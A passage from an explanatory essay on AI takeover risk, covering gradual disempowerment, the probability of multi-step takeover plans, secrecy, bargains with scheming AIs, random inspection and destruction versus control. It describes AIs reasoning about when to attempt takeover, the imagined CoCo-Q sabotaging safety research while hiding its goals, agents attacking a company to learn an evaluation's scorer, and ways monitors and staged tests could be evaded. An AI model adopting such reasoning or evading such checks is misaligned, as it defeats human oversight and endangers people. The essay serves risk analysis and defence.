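Christiano therefore thinks the relevant contest is between all the AI systems with such goals and everyone else. The systems wouldn't need to share a single goal, as Barak and Edelman suppose, as long as winning would let each achieve its own goal. Cold Takes similarly argues that if many companies and governments have AI, they may keep one another in check, but that this doesn't help if the AI systems on every side cooperate against people.

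Still, copies of a model can act alike without coordinating. Two copies might each pursue a high score on its own task, and one might report the other's misconduct if that raised its score. To revolt together, copies must also settle on a time, although each has seen different information, and each must predict that the others will join. Companies can reduce the risk of a shared flaw by using guards from several developers, though this helps less if all the developers train their models in similar ways.

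In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR reported in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked. Many agents can therefore do harm together without any evident long-range plan. The attack is very little evidence about takeover, however, because breaking into one company for a few days is far easier than keeping control of a society that is resisting.

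### Disempowerment without a plan

In his reply, Barak assumes that the danger comes from someone seeking power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their future even if no AI ever tried to take it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and for over a century about 60% of its output has gone to pay for labour. People have money to spend mainly because somebody needs their work. Governments likewise depend on citizens for taxes. People also have influence through voting, strikes and boycotts, but Kulveit and colleagues think much of it comes from being needed.

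If AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most work, firms that keep people in charge will lose business to firms that don't. Workers will have less reason to train for jobs that AI may soon do, which will make firms depend on AI even more. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to its citizens. People might try to protect their jobs through politics, but companies that profit from AI could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

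The process might feel like prosperity for a long time. Suppose AI systems direct 5% of an economy and people direct the rest. If the AI-directed part grows by 10% a year and the human-directed part by 2%, the two will be equal after about 39 years. By then the human-directed part will have more than doubled. After another 39 years people will direct about 5% of the economy, though that part will be nearly five times its original size. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their more extreme case, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford basic necessities.

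Gradual loss of control can happen without any AI or firm looking far ahead. A manager only has to notice that an AI would do a job more cheaply this year. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this kind of loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. People trying to prevent it do need foresight, because they have to work out which of many useful changes will leave them unable to reverse the rest. Unpredictability therefore makes their task harder.

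On the other hand, a slow process gives people time to observe the results and correct them. They don't have to predict the whole course of events if they can tax AI profits or change the law as problems appear. But this works only while the corrections are strong enough. In the example of the doubling number, a planner who could make only limited pushes could never bring the number back once it had gone too far. Here the process itself weakens the corrections, because people who lose economic power may also lose the political power they would need to regain it.

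The scenario rests on disputed assumptions about technology and politics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they combine a gradual loss of human power with uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving while firms still needed people for important work, people would keep much of the influence that this need gives them. They might also keep their share of the wealth by owning the companies that run the AI, or through a guaranteed income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people well off but doubt that they would stay in control.

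Losing power would be a catastrophe in the sense used here only if the loss were permanent. Most people in history have had little say in how their societies were run, and many of their descendants gained one. Kulveit and colleagues argue in reply that even the worst regimes of the past needed human workers and soldiers, so they tended to collapse if they failed to meet people's basic needs. A society that ran on AI labour could neglect those needs and survive. No such society has existed, so we can't judge from history whether people could regain power in one. They would have a better chance if they noticed the change early, but rising incomes would not reliably show whether it was happening.

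## The second conclusion: no takeover plan is reliable

People could lose power gradually without anyone planning it, but an AI that sets out to take over has to bring about one particular result while people try to stop it. Anyone who accepts the argument from unpredictability may conclude that even the best plan would probably fail, because a takeover would take many steps, each step would depend on how people react, and nobody can predict those reactions well. On this view, the curve that relates planning skill to the chance of a successful takeover is low as well as flat.

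### Twenty steps at 90%

A simple multiplication seems to support this. If a plan has 20 steps, each works 90% of the time regardless of the others, and one failure ruins everything, the chance of success is

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

or 12%. Each step would have to work 96.6% of the time to give the whole plan an even chance.

Political scientists know this calculation from *Implementation* (1973), Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's book about a federal programme to create jobs in Oakland, California. The programme needed about 70 separate agreements, so even with a 99% chance of getting each one, it had only about a 50% chance of getting them all. Alexander (1989) points out in *Improbable Implementation* that this reasoning makes it a paradox that any federal programme succeeds. Alexander tested the model and concluded that its apparent proof depends on its assumptions, that no evidence supports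 its probabilities, and that the model fits only one special case.

Nobody has evidence for the 90% in the takeover calculation either, or for the 20 steps. A plan has no natural number of steps. Someone could describe catching a train as 5 steps or as 50, and the chance of catching it would be the same.

What happens after a failure matters more. If the planner can retry each failed step once with the same 90% chance, a step fails only when both tries fail, which is 1% of the time. The plan's chance of success rises to 0.99^20, or 82%. But the second try may fail for the same reason as the first. If it works only half the time, the plan's chance of success is 36%.

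Steps may also succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, a single cause decides whether all 20 succeed, and the plan has a 90% chance even without retries. In a milder case, half of each step's 10% risk comes from one shared cause, such as a hidden monitoring system that would defeat every step. The plan's chance of success is then about 32%. Earlier steps can also change the odds of later ones. Money from an early success can pay for later steps, but opponents may become more alert as the plan proceeds.

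A capable planner would choose a plan with all this in mind. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post argued that an AI asked to solve a problem would come up with plans "that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". Such plans would have few fragile steps and a backup for each. People can look for plans like this too, but a superhuman planner may be much better at finding them.

### What secrecy costs

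Retries help this much only if a failed try does no lasting harm. In a takeover, a failed try might expose the plan and end it. The table shows how the chance of completing all 20 steps depends on that risk, if each try has a 90% chance of working:

| Chance that a failed try exposes the plan | One retry per step | Unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 100% |
| 10% | 68% | 80% |
| 50% | 32% | 34% |
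| 100% | 12% | 12% |

When half of all failures give the plan away, unlimited patience adds only two percentage points.

Secrecy also limits what the planner can observe, and a plan that relies on feedback needs frequent observations. An AI can't test whether its guards would notice something without risking that they will. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) notes that an AI may also suspect that any apparent chance to take over is a test. If developers stage nine convincing fakes for every real opportunity, an AI that would succeed in 90% of the real ones has only a 9% chance of success at each apparent opportunity. The developers would have to keep the fakes convincing as the AI got better at spotting them.

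But an AI could do some of the steps openly. It can earn money or win people's trust by doing legitimate work well, and it can try again when that goes badly. If it gets only one try at 3 of the 20 steps and can safely retry the others, the plan has a 61% chance of succeeding. So the reassuring conclusion depends heavily on how much of a takeover an AI would have to do in secret, and we can't work that out from chaos theory.

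### Friction in war

War gives a more realistic reason to expect plans to fail. In *On War*, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" for the small difficulties that separate real war from war on paper. He compared them to the troubles of a traveller who expects to finish the last two stages of a journey before nightfall, but finds no fresh horses, then hills and bad roads, and is glad to reach even a miserable lodging. An army meets friction everywhere because it consists of individuals, and even the least important of them can cause a delay. Rain can make a battalion's march take eight hours instead of three.

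An AI might suffer less from friction than an army does. Clausewitz thought danger and physical exertion might be the greatest causes of friction, and copies of a program don't get tired or run away under fire. The copies would still depend on power stations, deliveries and human helpers. *Concluding Remarks, Book 1*, a chapter of the same work, also lists information among the things that make war difficult, and an AI in hiding might have trouble getting reliable information. Clausewitz believed nobody could learn to deal with friction from theory alone, and an AI can't practice taking over a society.

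In *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War* (1992), the historian Alan Beyerchen argues that Clausewitz understood war as a nonlinear process. A small cause can have a large effect, and the whole differs from the sum of its parts, because each side reacts to the other. Clausewitz compares war to a pair of wrestlers, who get into positions neither could hold without the other's weight. Multiplying 20 fixed probabilities leaves out this interaction, since the chance that step 12 works depends on how the opponent responded to step 11.

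These reactions can help either side. Beyerchen describes how a defeat can lower an army's morale, causing desertions that lower it further. But a defeat can also rally the losing side. An AI's early success might therefore make the rest of a takeover much easier, or it might unite governments that had been quarrelling.

Beyerchen uses a pendulum swinging above three magnets to show how a simple system can follow a path that nobody can reproduce. The pendulum always comes to rest eventually, though, and if one magnet were much stronger than the others, an observer could make a good guess about where it would stop without being able to trace its path. Wars are often similar, in that one side wins even though both sides' plans go wrong.

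Beyerchen's case is an interpretation of Clausewitz, supported by quotations rather than by counts of how often plans fail. It is good evidence that a takeover would not go according to plan, but much weaker evidence that the AI would lose, because friction affects both sides and, as Beyerchen notes, good commanders try to exploit surprises.

### Whether an AI would try at poor odds

An AI that knows its chance of taking over is poor may decide not to try. In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats this decision as a choice between the AI's best way to seize power and its best alternative. In a simple version, a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed one is worth 0, and the alternative is worth N. The AI should try only if its chance of success is greater than N. If continuing to work for people is worth 0.3,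 it needs a chance above 30%. If it expects people to shut it down anyway, N is close to 0, and a 1% chance may be enough.

Carlsmith observes that much of the older literature imagines an AI that could take over very easily and in many ways. Such an AI has little reason to worry about failure. Without that assumption, he writes, it is harder to conclude that an AI would try to seize power from the claim that power would be useful to it. This gap in the older argument matters a great deal if takeover plans are unreliable.

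An AI may also misjudge its odds. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, which sets out an earlier version of Carlsmith's analysis, assumes that the AI estimates its chances reasonably well. But when an AI chooses among thousands of plans, one may look best only because of errors in the AI's model. Some AI systems might therefore attempt a takeover that they would reject if they knew the true odds.

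An AI that doesn't attempt a takeover now may only be waiting. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) describes CoCo-Q, an imaginary AI working inside an AI company in March 2028. CoCo-Q wants to seize power but knows that it can't. It sabotages some safety research, finds security holes but no promising way to use them, and never attempts a takeover. Its caution keeps the company from learning that anything is wrong. In December the company deploys a more capable successor that also has its own goals, and this eventually leads to a takeover.

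Waiting makes sense for an AI only if it will still be running later, or if its successors will want what it wants. An AI with a 2% chance of success now and a 20% chance in a year should wait if it has more than a one-in-ten chance of surviving until then with its goals intact. Otherwise it should act now. Redwood Research argues that an early AI should expect more capable models to replace it and can't count on them to share its goals. It could secretly try to influence their training so that they do, but its own developers had failed to give it their goals even while working openly.

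Researchers who study bargaining have found the same pattern in conflicts between states. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) explains that a side growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms later, so its declining rival may prefer to act while it still can. An AI that faces replacement is declining relative to its successors. People may be declining relative to AI, which could give them a reason to act first as well.

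Redwood Research is more hopeful and argues that the early AI might accept a deal because its position is weak. The company would give money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal its real goals, stop its sabotage and report the security holes it had found.

The price of such a deal depends on the AI's odds and on its attitude to risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI that has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and values each extra unit of resources equally. People would have to offer it more than half of everything. The essay proposes training AI systems to value w dollars at

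u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

so that the first few hundred dollars provide nearly all the benefit. If such an AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise, about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. At takeover odds of 2%, the same formula gives about $4, whereas an AI that values all resources equally would still want more than 2% of the universe. The proposal comes with some possible training methods and reasons for cautious optimism, but developers would first have to show that the training works.

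Even the cheap deal fails if the AI thinks a successful rebellion is more likely than payment. An AI that gave itself a 2% chance of taking over would refuse any sum if it thought the chance of being paid was 1%. People and AIs may well have little trust in each other. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that bargains between them are especially likely to break down, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. As a legal remedy, Salib and Goldstein (2026) suggest giving AI systems the right to make contracts and hold property, as companies can. According to Mohseni, they set aside the most capable AIs, which may need nothing from people.

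The post *a taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned ais* treats the value of a deal as roughly a product of several factors, including what each side gains and how far each can trust the other. A company may lack the authority to promise what the AI wants, and the AI can't easily prove that it has given up on a takeover. The period when an AI is capable enough to need a deal and weak enough to accept one may also be short. According to the post, none of these barriers rules out every deal. Still, multiplying uncertain factors counts against complicated bargains, just as it does against complicated takeover plans.

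A bargain can also leave people worse off than they were before AI. Mohseni points out that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed. If people would lose half of what they have in a conflict, they have a reason to accept any peaceful deal that leaves them with more than half. So an AI with little chance of taking over might still gain a lot if it could do enough damage in a fight.

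### Repeated attempts

Many poor chances can add up to a good one. If 50 AI systems each make an independent attempt with a 2% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

The result depends on the attempts being independent, as it did with the 20 steps. If the 2% reflects doubt about whether the world's defences have one particular hole, and all 50 attempts rely on that hole, the chance that at least one works is still 2%, because either they all work or none do.

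Failures may also warn people. If each failed attempt has a 20% chance of leading to defences that stop all later ones, the overall chance of a takeover falls from 64% to about 9%. But people would have to recognise the failure as a takeover attempt, and it could look like an ordinary software fault. Later AI systems might also learn from the failure if accounts of it got into their training data.

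The first AIs to attempt a takeover are unlikely to be typical, because cautious ones will wait. Early attempts should come mostly from systems that overestimate their chances or expect to be replaced soon. Clumsy attempts would help defenders by making the danger harder to dismiss. In Redwood Research's story, company leaders and governments reject calls to slow down because no major incident has happened.

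If people rely on AI systems to keep other AI systems in check, all of those systems might also rebel at the same time. Carlsmith points out that they wouldn't have to cooperate. People could lose control if each system stopped taking orders and acted independently.

### Unpredictability for the defenders

Defenders' plans can fail for the same reasons. To stop a takeover, somebody may have to notice it, experts may have to agree on what is happening, officials may have to decide to act, and the shutdown has to work. If each has a 90% chance, all four happen only 66% of the time. Beyerchen reads Clausewitz as saying that organisations are always slower and less flexible than the events they try to control. This is probably truer of governments than of AI systems.

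But defenders can openly run drills, publish their mistakes and try again, while an AI that has to keep its plan secret mostly can't. Defenders can also make themselves harder to predict. Another commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post suggested basing decisions on random numbers that an AI can't influence.

For example, inspectors could check a random tenth of everything an AI does. If its plan includes 20 actions that would give it away, the chance that none of them is inspected is only 12%. This is the same calculation as for the 20-step plan, but here the chances really are independent because the inspectors choose at random. The inspectors must also recognise an incriminating action when they see one. If they recognise only one in ten of those they inspect, the plan escapes detection 82% of the time. A more capable AI could presumably make its actions look more innocent, so random inspection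 works best alongside tools that help inspectors understand the actions they inspect.

### Destruction is easier than control

An AI that wants control has to steer the world into a narrow range of outcomes and keep it there. Destruction requires less foresight, since an arsonist can do damage without being able to predict which houses a fire will reach. If an AI had a 2% chance of losing control each year, it would have about a 36% chance of keeping control for 50 years. One participant in the discussion of Heninger and Johnson's post similarly said that chaos restricts what an AI can aim at much more than the damage it might do.

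An AI could therefore cause a catastrophe even if its takeover fails. Suppose that step 8 of the 20-step plan with no retries gives the AI the means to kill most people. About 43% of all attempts get that far and 12% succeed, which leaves 31% that fail when the AI already has those means. The AI might then use them in a last effort to win or to carry out a threat that people had ignored, or it might give up. An AI that still needs people to run power stations and make computer chips has a strong reason not to kill them, but that reason weakens as machines take over the work.

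Killing most people would still be very hard. They live all over the world, and they would respond to an attack by isolating the sick, moving away or shutting down the machines. Destruction takes less precision than control, but it may take almost as much capability. If so, few attempts would reach the dangerous stage and then fail.

It therefore matters which steps the defences target. In the example, defences that make the first eight steps harder reduce the risk of both catastrophe and takeover. Stronger defences against the last 12 steps might lower each step's chance of success from 90% to 80%. The chance of a takeover would then fall from 12% to 3%, but the share of attempts that fail after the AI has the means to kill most people would rise from 31% to 40%.
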